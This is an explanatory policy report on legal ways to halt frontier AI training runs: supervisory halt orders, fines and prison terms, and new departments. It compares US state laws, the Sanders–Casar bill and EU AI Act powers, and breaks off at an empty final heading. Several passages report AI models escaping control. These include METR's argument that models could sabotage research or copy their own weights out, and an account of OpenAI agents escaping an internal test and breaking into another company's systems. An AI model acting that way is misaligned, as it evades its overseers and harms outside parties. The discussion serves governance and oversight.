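# Halting AI Training Runs: Supervisory Agencies Compared with Criminal Penalties and New Departments

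## What is a training run, and how could the law stop one?

A training run is the entire computation, from start to final saved version, that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model or trains an existing one further. A run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Product regulation usually applies when a finished product is about to reach customers or has already hurt one. Some legislators, researchers and AI companies now think this is too late for frontier models, and want rules that apply during training.

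Their proposals come in three main forms. First, governments could let a supervisor issue halt orders, which tell a developer to stop a run temporarily or for good. A supervisor is a public body that has continuing access to developers and can give them binding orders. Second, governments could punish developers who break a rule or cause harm. Third, they could create a new government department to license and oversee the work. A country doesn't have to pick only one of these, although people often argue as if it did. Knowing what happens during a run makes the reason easier to see.

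### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made up of many layers of small, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Training means adjusting the weights until the network does what the developer wants, and the finished list of weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run it.

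The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, the developer begins pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. For text, the task is usually to predict what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm changes the weights slightly, and after enough repetitions the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. Pretraining is the stage that takes weeks or months and a huge number of chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

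The developer then trains the base model for particular uses. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of medical scans. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and the training software scores the attempt and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers test the model and repeat this kind of training until it meets their specification.

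Reinforcement learning deserves lawmakers' attention because a model can act on real computers while it is still being trained. During pretraining the network mostly processes existing material, but during reinforcement learning it produces outputs of its own, so the run contains a great deal of inference (running a model to produce outputs). If the developer wants a model that can do computer work, those outputs include running code and using software tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counts its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine an advanced model, tools, sensitive systems and network connections.

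According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the base model exists, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models bigger. A power to halt only a large pretraining run would therefore miss a good part of what makes a model capable. Developers also keep fine-tuning a model after release to keep it up to date, so training has no clear end.

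Throughout a run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Their original purpose is to protect against hardware failures, which happen constantly with so many chips and could erase weeks of work if there were no recent copy. Checkpoints also let staff test a half-trained model while the main run continues, or go back to an earlier version when something goes wrong.

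Checkpoints make a halt order milder than it sounds, because the developer can resume from the last saved copy. A temporary stop delays the run and leaves chips idle, but the work already done isn't lost. However, a model that has had 80% of its planned training still exists as a file after the halt, and it may already have most of whatever ability worried the supervisor. A careful order would have to cover who may copy, run or further train the saved versions, as well as requiring the developer to stop training.

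Once a model is good enough, the developer's own employees start to use it. This is already deployment, which means making a model available to users inside or outside the company. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers usually use, test and revise a model internally for weeks or months before any public release. Most leading companies release a model by keeping the weights on computers they control and letting customers use it over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

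### Danger before release, and what a halt can undo

The case for acting before release rests on the claim that a model can do serious harm while it is still inside the company. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this argument most directly. METR argues that merely possessing a powerful model creates risks for everybody else, unlike cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer and checks before release make sense. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. The model could do this during training as well as during internal use. A safety test just before release would come too late for all of these risks. METR compares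 powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where security rules apply long before anybody puts the results to use.

That essay is an argument rather than a body of evidence, and when METR published it in January 2025, its claims about models with unintended goals were largely a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, still judged that AI systems at the time could not escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Milder versions of the worry have since become hard to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test and broke into another company's systems. The incident fell far short of a permanent loss of control, but it happened before release.

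Outsiders have little chance of noticing such things. When a public product goes wrong, users complain and the company often fixes it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. Rules in California, New York and the European Union do require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) criticises existing frameworks for not specifying what developers must reveal. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino's (2026) article for Fortune, the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases companies had not put safeguards on the models they use internally. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, shares this concern and concludes that safeguards have to cover risky internal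 uses. These complaints are mostly about trained models, so they support earlier oversight in general, but they support a power to stop training only to the extent that the danger begins during the run.

Stopping a training run is physically simple. A large run needs many chips working together and a lot of electricity, and it stops if it loses either. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that cuts off a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

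Finished weights are harder to control than a training run. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and running it takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them, because any number of people may hold copies, and much the same is true if the weights have been stolen.

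METR points out that a company can end the risk of misuse by customers by taking a model offline, and the risk of misuse by staff by ending internal use. Ending a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. A halt order does prevent the model from becoming more capable, which is a reason to halt early, when a thief would get a less capable model.

### Timing, sanction and institution

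A halt order is a legal way to intervene during a training run. A penalty punishes a developer who has done wrong. Creating a department determines who does the work, but not what powers that body has or when it may use them.

The three can therefore be combined in almost any way. An existing regulator could have the power to halt a run, while a new department could be limited to collecting reports. A halt order needs some penalty behind it, or a developer could treat it as advice. Somebody must also discover the offence and bring the case, and that body may or may not specialise in AI. One statute can contain all of this. For example, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 combines a ban, a pause in development and a new department (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

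Legislators have two separate choices to make: whether the power to halt a training run should go to an existing agency or a new one, and whether ignoring an order should lead to a fine for the company or prison for its directors. Arguing for fines instead of a department confuses the two, because it compares a punishment with an office.

Penalties also differ in what triggers them. An act-based penalty applies when somebody does a forbidden thing, such as starting a run without a licence, whether or not harm follows. A harm-based penalty or liability applies only once harm has occurred. An unlicensed run could therefore be a crime on its first day, months before the model is capable of hurting anyone, so it is a little misleading to describe both kinds as acting "after the fact". But a criminal charge does not itself stop the run, which can continue while lawyers prepare the case unless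 a court or a supervisor also orders a stop.

### One imagined run from planning to release

Suppose a company plans a new frontier model in January and releases it in October. In this invented timeline, the stages come in a realistic order but overlap less than they would in practice. The powers and offences below are options for a legislature.

| When | What the developer does | What a supervisor could do | What could bring a penalty |
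|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | Plans the run, reserves chips, prepares data | Demand notice and a risk assessment; refuse approval | Hiding the plan; giving false information |
| March–May | Pretrains the base model, saving checkpoints | Inspect; test checkpoints; order a halt | Starting without approval; defying a halt order |
| June–July | Fine-tunes; runs reinforcement learning with tools | Test behaviour; order a halt; restrict use of checkpoints | Concealing an incident; defying a halt order |
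| August–September | Lets employees use the model | Limit or stop internal use | Breaking the limits on internal use |
| October | Releases the model | Withhold approval; demand more tests | Releasing without approval |
| Afterwards | Updates the model; responds to problems | Order the company to take the service offline | Causing harm |

A new department has no column because it would be one candidate for the supervisor's job. An existing agency would be another.

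Suppose that in June a test of a checkpoint shows that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. A supervisor with a halt power could stop the reinforcement learning that week and restrict access to the saved copies, if it learned of the result. If the law contained only a harm-based penalty, no public body would have grounds to act yet, although fear of the penalty might persuade the company to stop voluntarily. An act-based penalty would help if the law forbade continuing the run after such a result, but the run would probably end before the case did. If the law required approval only at release, the government could keep the model from the public in October, but the company would already have had a model with this ability for four months.

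Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a system that covers most of this timeline. Developers would notify the government before starting any run above a compute threshold (a set number of calculations). Over time, they could also be required to assess the risks and then to get approval first, as is already required for rocket launches. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules, and might sanction the laboratories and data centres responsible. Eventually a regulator could also decide whether a high-risk model may go on the market.

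The halt in this sketch responds mainly to a breach of procedure, such as a company's failure to give notice. A run that follows every procedure but turns dangerous in its ninth week is a harder case, because the supervisor has to know what is happening inside it. Belfield was also writing when it was reasonable to picture a few companies doing one or two enormous runs a year. So much now depends on reinforcement learning that a single approval in February seems insufficient. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, implies another approval partway through, because the company thinks structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In the imagined timeline, that would mean a decision in June and perhaps several more in the following weeks.

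### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Companies prepared for dangers during development before they faced them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model that reached its "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. In September 2026 a model reached that level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

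That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, Associated Press, 2026). By October OpenAI was asking for government help in pacing development, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. By then it had again paused training of its most advanced models, and it set its own condition for resuming, which was that it be confident it had additional safeguards.

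## What can fines and prison terms achieve?

When OpenAI paused its training in 2026, it also chose the condition for starting again. A government could influence such a decision without sending anyone into the company, by threatening fines, damages for victims, or prison for the people in charge if the company chooses wrongly. Long before frontier AI, economists worked out when such threats are enough and when the law has to intervene before harm occurs.

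### Liability or regulation

The usual starting point is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, which compares two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, a company may do as it likes but pays for the harm it causes. Under safety regulation, officials set rules that the company must follow from the start.

Four things decide whether liability or regulation works better. The first is who understands the risks. If a company understands its own risks better than officials do, liability works better because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. The second is whether the company can pay for all the harm it might cause, since one that can't has too little reason to prevent it. The third is whether companies can escape lawsuits, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm back to them. The fourth is administrative cost. Liability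 costs less to run because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike.

For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more about their models than any official, which favours liability. But a single catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and if a criminal used a stolen model to design a pathogen, the victims might never learn which model was involved. The expense of inspection matters less than usual because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

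In the 1983 working version of the paper, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, if one accepts the warnings about it. But Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that regulation and liability each fail alone. Regulators set the wrong standard because they don't know enough, and under liability companies take too little care because they may avoid paying. Using both is generally better than relying on either.

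*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) sorts legal tools by the type of sanction, the stage at which the law acts and who takes the action. For example, a public prosecutor has to bring a criminal case, while a claim for damages usually comes from the victim. Different harms call for different tools, so showing that fines work well for illegal parking proves very little about AI.

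### The arithmetic of deterrence

A developer that cares only about money will go ahead with a forbidden run if

G > p × F

where G is its gain from going ahead, p is the probability of punishment and F is the size of the penalty. Gary Becker, the economist who introduced this way of thinking about crime in 1968, saw that p and F can replace each other. A government can halve the number of detectives, double the fines and leave the expected penalty unchanged. Since detectives cost money and fines bring it in, the theory seems to recommend rare but enormous fines. However, this works only while offenders can pay them.

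Suppose, for illustration, that a company has $50 billion in assets and expects to gain $5 billion from a training run. The run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $1 trillion. If it does, there is an 80% chance that a court holds the company responsible. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the gain, so everyone else would prefer the run not to start.

If the company could pay the whole $1 trillion, it would agree that the run should not go ahead. Its expected bill would be 0.01 × 0.8 × $1 trillion, or $8 billion. But the most it can lose is $50 billion, which reduces the expected bill to $400 million, so the run goes ahead. Economists such as Shavell call this the judgment-proof problem. Raising the legal penalty to $10 trillion wouldn't help, because the company would still lose only what it owns.

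An act-based fine, charged for starting the run without approval, works better. The company pays it whether or not a catastrophe follows, so a much smaller amount is enough.

| Rule | Chance that the company pays | Amount | Expected cost | Does the run start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, if the company could pay in full | 0.8% | $1 trillion | $8 billion | No |
| Liability, limited to what the company owns | 0.8% | $50 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes |
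| Fine for the unapproved run, good detection | 50% | $12 billion | $6 billion | No |
| Fine for the unapproved run, poor detection | 5% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |

The last row shows that act-based fines have a ceiling too. In this example, even a fine that takes the entire company won't deter violations unless the government catches more than one offender in ten (the $5 billion gain divided by the company's $50 billion value). Actual proposals are much smaller. The Senate bill described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Over a hundred-day run, the minimum fine would total $100 million, a fiftieth of the gain in this example.

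Act-based penalties have a drawback of their own. *The Scope of Punishment*, by Garoupa and Obidzinski, found that in a simple model act-based penalties deter exactly as well as harm-based ones but punish more people. In the example, 99 out of every 100 such runs would have caused no catastrophe. A legislature that wants this kind of penalty must be willing to punish the developers behind those 99 runs, as it already punishes drunk drivers who get home safely.

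### What prison adds, and what it can't reach

Prison gets around the limit on what a company can pay, because even people with little money have years of life to lose. It also punishes the person responsible more often. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, most of whom had no say in the run, while the executive who approved it may have left with a bonus. Companies can sometimes reimburse an employee's fine or buy insurance against it, but nobody else can serve the employee's prison sentence. Prison also keeps the person from running another laboratory during the sentence.

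Criminal penalties also have drawbacks. A prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person, which may be hard when hundreds of people contribute to a frontier run and each knows only part of it. Supervisors depend on engineers' candour, and the threat of prosecution may make engineers secretive. In the United States, individuals can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them, so an engineer who would have told an inspector about a worrying test might call a lawyer instead.

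Punishment also can't undo the harm. For most crimes this is tolerable, because the main purpose of punishment is to discourage the next one, but a catastrophe that kills millions has to be prevented the first time. If an AI system took power from humanity altogether, there might be no court left to convict anyone. Punishment would then be least likely for the worst outcome, and a company that considered only its own risk of punishment could ignore that outcome.

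A probably more common problem is that a developer sincerely believes its system is safe. How much liability deters a company depends on the company's own estimate of the danger. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1%, as before, but the engineers put it at 1 in 10,000. Even a company with unlimited money would then expect to pay only $80 million, and would start the run. A 20-year sentence for causing a catastrophe likewise has little effect on people who don't expect to cause one. Competition makes this worse, because if several companies have different estimates, the one most willing to go ahead tends to be the one that has underestimated the danger most.

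A penalty for a specific act can deter developers who sincerely believe their system is safe, but only if they can recognise the forbidden act without first agreeing that the system is dangerous. A rule against using more than a set amount of compute without approval meets this condition, but a rule against training a system that could escape human control does not, because these developers will assume it applies to somebody else's system.

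### The evidence on certainty and severity

The equation treats a higher chance of punishment and a harsher punishment as equally good. Research on actual offenders does not support this. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much stronger evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime than that severity does. More precisely, the risk of getting caught seems to deter people, and making long sentences longer adds little.

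The best studies in this field use events that changed either the likelihood of being caught or the severity of the penalty, but not both. After the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, police began guarding Jewish institutions around the clock, and car theft on the guarded blocks fell by about three-quarters, though the penalty for it had not changed. Research on California's "three strikes" law tested severity. People with two qualifying convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony, and researchers compared them with people who had also stood trial twice for qualifying offences but were convicted of a lesser offence the second time. Arrests were about 20% lower among those facing the long sentence, so severity had some effect, but a small one given the length of the sentence. In New Jersey, researchers randomly assigned people who had not paid court-ordered fines to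 different kinds of enforcement, and the prospect of a short but imminent jail term made them more likely to pay.

Car thieves are a poor guide to how a company with a legal department and a risk committee would respond to penalties. A company is more likely to weigh the risk of punishment, and it might take a severe but unlikely penalty more seriously than a 19-year-old would. Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and two colleagues reviewed evidence closer to the AI case in *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016). They searched for published and unpublished studies of offending by companies and their staff, and combined the results statistically. They looked separately at new laws, punitive sanctions, the work of regulatory agencies (such as inspections), and combinations of these.

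Results for single measures were mixed. Regular inspections looked promising when the agency also educated or cooperated with the industry, and the reviewers expected a mixture of measures to have the largest effect. This evidence is weaker than Nagin's because corporate offences usually enter the statistics only when somebody finds them, so a new team of inspectors can raise recorded crime while actual crime falls. Still, both reviews agree that it is important for someone to be looking for offences.

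For AI, this suggests that whether anyone would notice the offence matters more than whether the maximum sentence is 10 years or 20. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken out of a test in July 2026. A prosecutor outside the company would presumably have taken longer.

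### Twenty years in prison: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Casar that also contains a pause, a charter requirement and a new department, has the harshest penalties that any American legislator has proposed for AI development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that they published before introducing the bill, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations. These penalties would apply to attempts to break or get around the rules as well as to completed violations. According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, the corporate death penalty means that a company would lose its charter and be forced to dissolve permanently. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI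 Models*, adds that employees could face 10-year bans from the industry.

Most of the offences are act-based. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Deployment includes use inside the company, and because the bill covers funding, investors could be guilty as well as engineers.

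The sponsors say that the 20-year maximum is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but their summary doesn't name a statute. The obvious comparison is the main weapons offence in the Atomic Energy Act, which carries at least 25 years in prison, and possibly life, for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing or possessing an atomic weapon without authority. The 20-year figure matches the penalty for a different federal crime, helping a foreign terrorist power with a nuclear weapons programme.

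An unlicensed reactor is arguably a better analogy for an unlicensed training run, since a reactor is illegal only without permission. Under the Atomic Energy Act, wilfully building or operating one without a licence carries up to 10 years in prison, or up to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Sanders–Casar bill would therefore punish developers more harshly than people who run illegal reactors, but less harshly than people who build illegal bombs. That is defensible if frontier AI is roughly as dangerous as the sponsors believe.

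Nuclear law has an advantage over the AI bill, however, because a reactor is a physical object and its owner knows they have one.

#### Does the bill require a guilty mind?

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustified risk and ignore it. An executive who read a report that a checkpoint could probably automate AI research, and ordered the run to continue, would be reckless. If the executive had never suspected this, it would at most be carelessness, which a recklessness standard doesn't punish.

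Recklessness seems the right standard. If the law required intent, it would excuse everyone who knew of the danger and hoped for the best, and those are the people the sponsors are most worried about. But a recklessness standard gives companies a reason not to test their models, because a company that tests for a forbidden trait, finds it and carries on is much easier to convict than one that never ran the test. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person already believed that the fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. A bill with these penalties would therefore need to make testing compulsory.

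#### Would developers know what is forbidden?

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is invalid if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide for themselves. Vagueness is the bill's greatest weakness. According to Reason, a precursor characteristic is one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody knows what leads to superintelligence, and competent researchers could disagree about whether almost any feature of a modern model meets that definition.

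The six listed traits are more definite but still too vague. Roll Call mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans in a sense. Presumably no prosecutor would charge its author, but the vagueness rule is supposed to keep the law from depending on prosecutors' good sense.

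Another listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate such research and can hack into computers, which is also on the list. On that reading, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect, just by possessing their existing models. Anyone who had downloaded a capable enough open model might be breaking it too. The sponsors may not mind the first result, since they want to stop the leading companies. But their summary gives the new agency the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they would rather see existing models repaired than their owners imprisoned, and a criminal statute needs to make that clear.

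The Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests how a challenge might go. The Court struck down a clause that gave longer sentences to people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was, which the Court found hopelessly uncertain. It said it had no general objection to laws under which a jury judges the risk of what a defendant actually did. By that logic, the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is vulnerable because it requires a guess about a future technology. A specific trait that a published test can measure in an actual model would stand a better chance. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's pause covers systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would also stand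 a better chance, because an engineer can calculate that number.

#### Closing the company

Dissolution comes closest to taking everything a company owns, so the arithmetic for the largest fine in the table also applies to it. The case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen should also make legislators cautious about it. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice over its work for Enron, the energy company that had collapsed the year before. The firm fell apart, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the judge had not made clear enough to the jury that it could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then the firm could not be restored. A prosecutor who remembers that case may hesitate to ask for dissolution, and a company that expects hesitation will estimate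 a lower p.

Dissolving a company also leaves its model intact. A competitor would want the weights, the chips and the staff, so the dissolution order would have to deal with each. The 10-year industry ban looks more useful in this respect. It keeps the people who broke the rules away from frontier models, costs the public almost nothing and is much easier to reverse after a mistake. American courts already bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as company directors.

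The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September, ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) gave it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, but Wilkins described it as gaining steam in November, after the Democrats had won their majority. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. This shorter bill would still need to define the phrase, which Reason notes appears only once in the existing bill, without a definition.

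### The penalties states have adopted

American states have already passed penalties for frontier developers, though on a very different scale. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

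A company that fails to publish or report as required, makes false statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

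Neither law carries a prison term or forbids dangerous training runs as such. A $1 million penalty is 1/5,000 of the $5 billion gain in the illustrative example, so a company that wanted to go ahead could treat it as a small fee even if punishment were certain. These penalties are therefore almost no deterrent to training.

Penalties make more sense as a way to get information. Filing an honest report costs a company very little, so a modest penalty may be enough to make it worthwhile, particularly when a lie would also publicly embarrass the company. Both laws are act-based in this respect, because a company can break them by keeping quiet about an incident that hurt nobody. American hazardous waste law goes further, since failing to report a release of dangerous substances can lead to prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself. A similar clause for AI incidents would be much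 easier to draft than a ban on superintelligence, and it would help whichever body had the power to halt a run.

SB 53 also lets a company write much of the rule that it can later be punished for breaking, so a company that promises little in its framework has little to violate. The sponsors of the federal bill have noticed that such promises can be weak. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all said in some form that they would stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI's pauses partly answer that charge, but it would have faced no penalty designed for skipping them.

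California is relying on more than small penalties. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in at another company. Its central allegation, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case came four months after the event, and a judgment could take years. Even so, liability works reasonably well for this kind of harm, because the damage was limited, investigators traced it to a known company, and that company can pay. A win for California will give other developers reason to raise their own estimates of p, while a loss will show them that an escaped agent can cost its developer very little in court.

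### How criminal law can act early

Criminal penalties can apply before a disaster, which strengthens the case for them. A law can make it a crime to start an unapproved run. If the law also covers attempts, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, a developer who has reserved the chips and loaded the data may be guilty before the run begins. Under general federal conspiracy law, people who agree to commit a federal crime are guilty as soon as one of them takes a step towards it.

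Once there is a crime to investigate, the government gains powers that can stop a training run. A judge can issue a search warrant within hours, by telephone if necessary, and the warrant can cover equipment intended for use in a crime as well as evidence of one already committed. Officers could seize the saved checkpoints or the computers that control the run. Depending on the statute, the government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys it risks immediate punishment for contempt.

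The Atomic Energy Act lets the government seek an injunction even when somebody is only about to break the law. In March 1979 the government used this power against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked publication within days. In September a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case because the secret was already out. An injunction could stop a training run just as quickly, but it could fail to stop the spread of finished weights once someone else had published them.

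This reply defeats the claim that penalties always come too late, but it leaves criminal law dependent on information that it has no regular way of getting. To obtain a warrant, an investigator must show probable cause to believe that there has been a crime, and an unlawful training run looks the same from outside the building as a lawful one. Unless an employee comes forward, someone must already have been monitoring the run.

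A halt order helps with several of these difficulties. It names the run, so the statute's vague definition of a dangerous system matters less. Executives who have received the order can't say they didn't know, and a sincere belief that the model is safe doesn't excuse continuing. Above all, a supervisor who has just told a company to stop will check whether it has. That brings p close to 1, so a fine the company can afford becomes large enough to deter.

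The fine has to be larger than the developer's expected profit from the run. Suppose the finished model in the illustrative example would be worth $8 billion and the run costs $3 billion, which gives the original gain of $5 billion. By the last week, the company has already spent nearly all of the $3 billion and can't recover it by stopping, so it stands to gain almost the full $8 billion by defying the order. The penalty has to exceed that amount. A legislature that based it on expected profit would set it too low for the end of the run, when the model is at its most capable.

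## Which powers to stop a run do governments already have?

A fine for defying a halt order is useful only if someone can lawfully give the order. At the end of 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States expressly lets officials stop a training run. Authorities in both can cut off users' access to a finished model, and the US government did so in June 2026. Some of these powers might also cover training, but a developer would have good grounds to challenge most attempts to use them that way.

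### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on the most advanced ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence. The four most relevant provisions, whose text the Commission publishes, are *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

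| Article | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a company is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with its own staff or independent experts | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance or mitigation measures; request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where "necessary and appropriate"; mitigation measures require serious concern arising from an evaluation |
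| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | After an intentional or negligent breach, including a refusal to carry out a requested measure |

The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request under Article 93. Christoph puts a fine of 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, far more than the American state penalties. A 3% fine might still not be enough. The developer in the earlier example expected to gain $5 billion from its run, and the fine would outweigh that only if the company's turnover exceeded about $167 billion a year. Most companies would probably worry more about losing European customers.

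The Commission's right to inspect a company is unusually strong. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets evaluators demand the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, up to everything that the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. A supervisor with the power to halt a run would need much the same access.

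The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but did not change these four articles. The main delay it introduced was to separate duties for AI systems in high-risk uses.

### Does the Act reach training?

None of the measures listed in Article 93 is specifically about training. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its availability to customers. "Mitigation measures" is broader, and pausing training would be an obvious way to mitigate some risks. But the Commission has to evaluate the model first, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under European Commission guidance, placing a model on the market means making it available for the first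 time. On a plain reading, then, a model still in pretraining isn't yet covered.

The Act arguably does apply to a model before its release, because the European Commission says that companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. However, a duty to tell the Commission about a run doesn't imply that the Commission may stop it.

The Commission has a stronger case for stopping a run when the model is already on the market and the developer keeps training it. The exclusion for unreleased models no longer clearly applies, so the Commission could evaluate the model, find a serious risk and request that the developer stop training it as a mitigation measure. This reading would not cover a new, unreleased base model.

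A company could also agree to a pause. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that had paused voluntarily could then no longer decide alone when to resume. This seems the most promising way to use the existing Act on a training run, because a company that has offered to stop is unlikely to spend years disputing the Commission's right to accept.

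In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The rules give keeping a model off the market as one example, so other measures are possible, perhaps including a halt to training. But the Commission must already have evidence that, on its face, shows a breach of the Act, so it could not use this power against a run that was dangerous but broke no rule. A developer could also object that interim measures appear only in the Commission's procedural rules, not in Article 93, and that the Commission therefore gave itself a power the legislature never granted.

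The European Commission's powers are limited because most frontier developers are American, and it can't send an official to switch off a data centre in Texas. It can threaten to close the European market to a model, but a company that doesn't plan to sell the model there has little to lose.

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures that took effect in August 2023, have a similar limit. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Officials can order a provider to suspend a service in serious cases, but the measures give them no comparable power over a private training run.

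### How the Commission has used its powers

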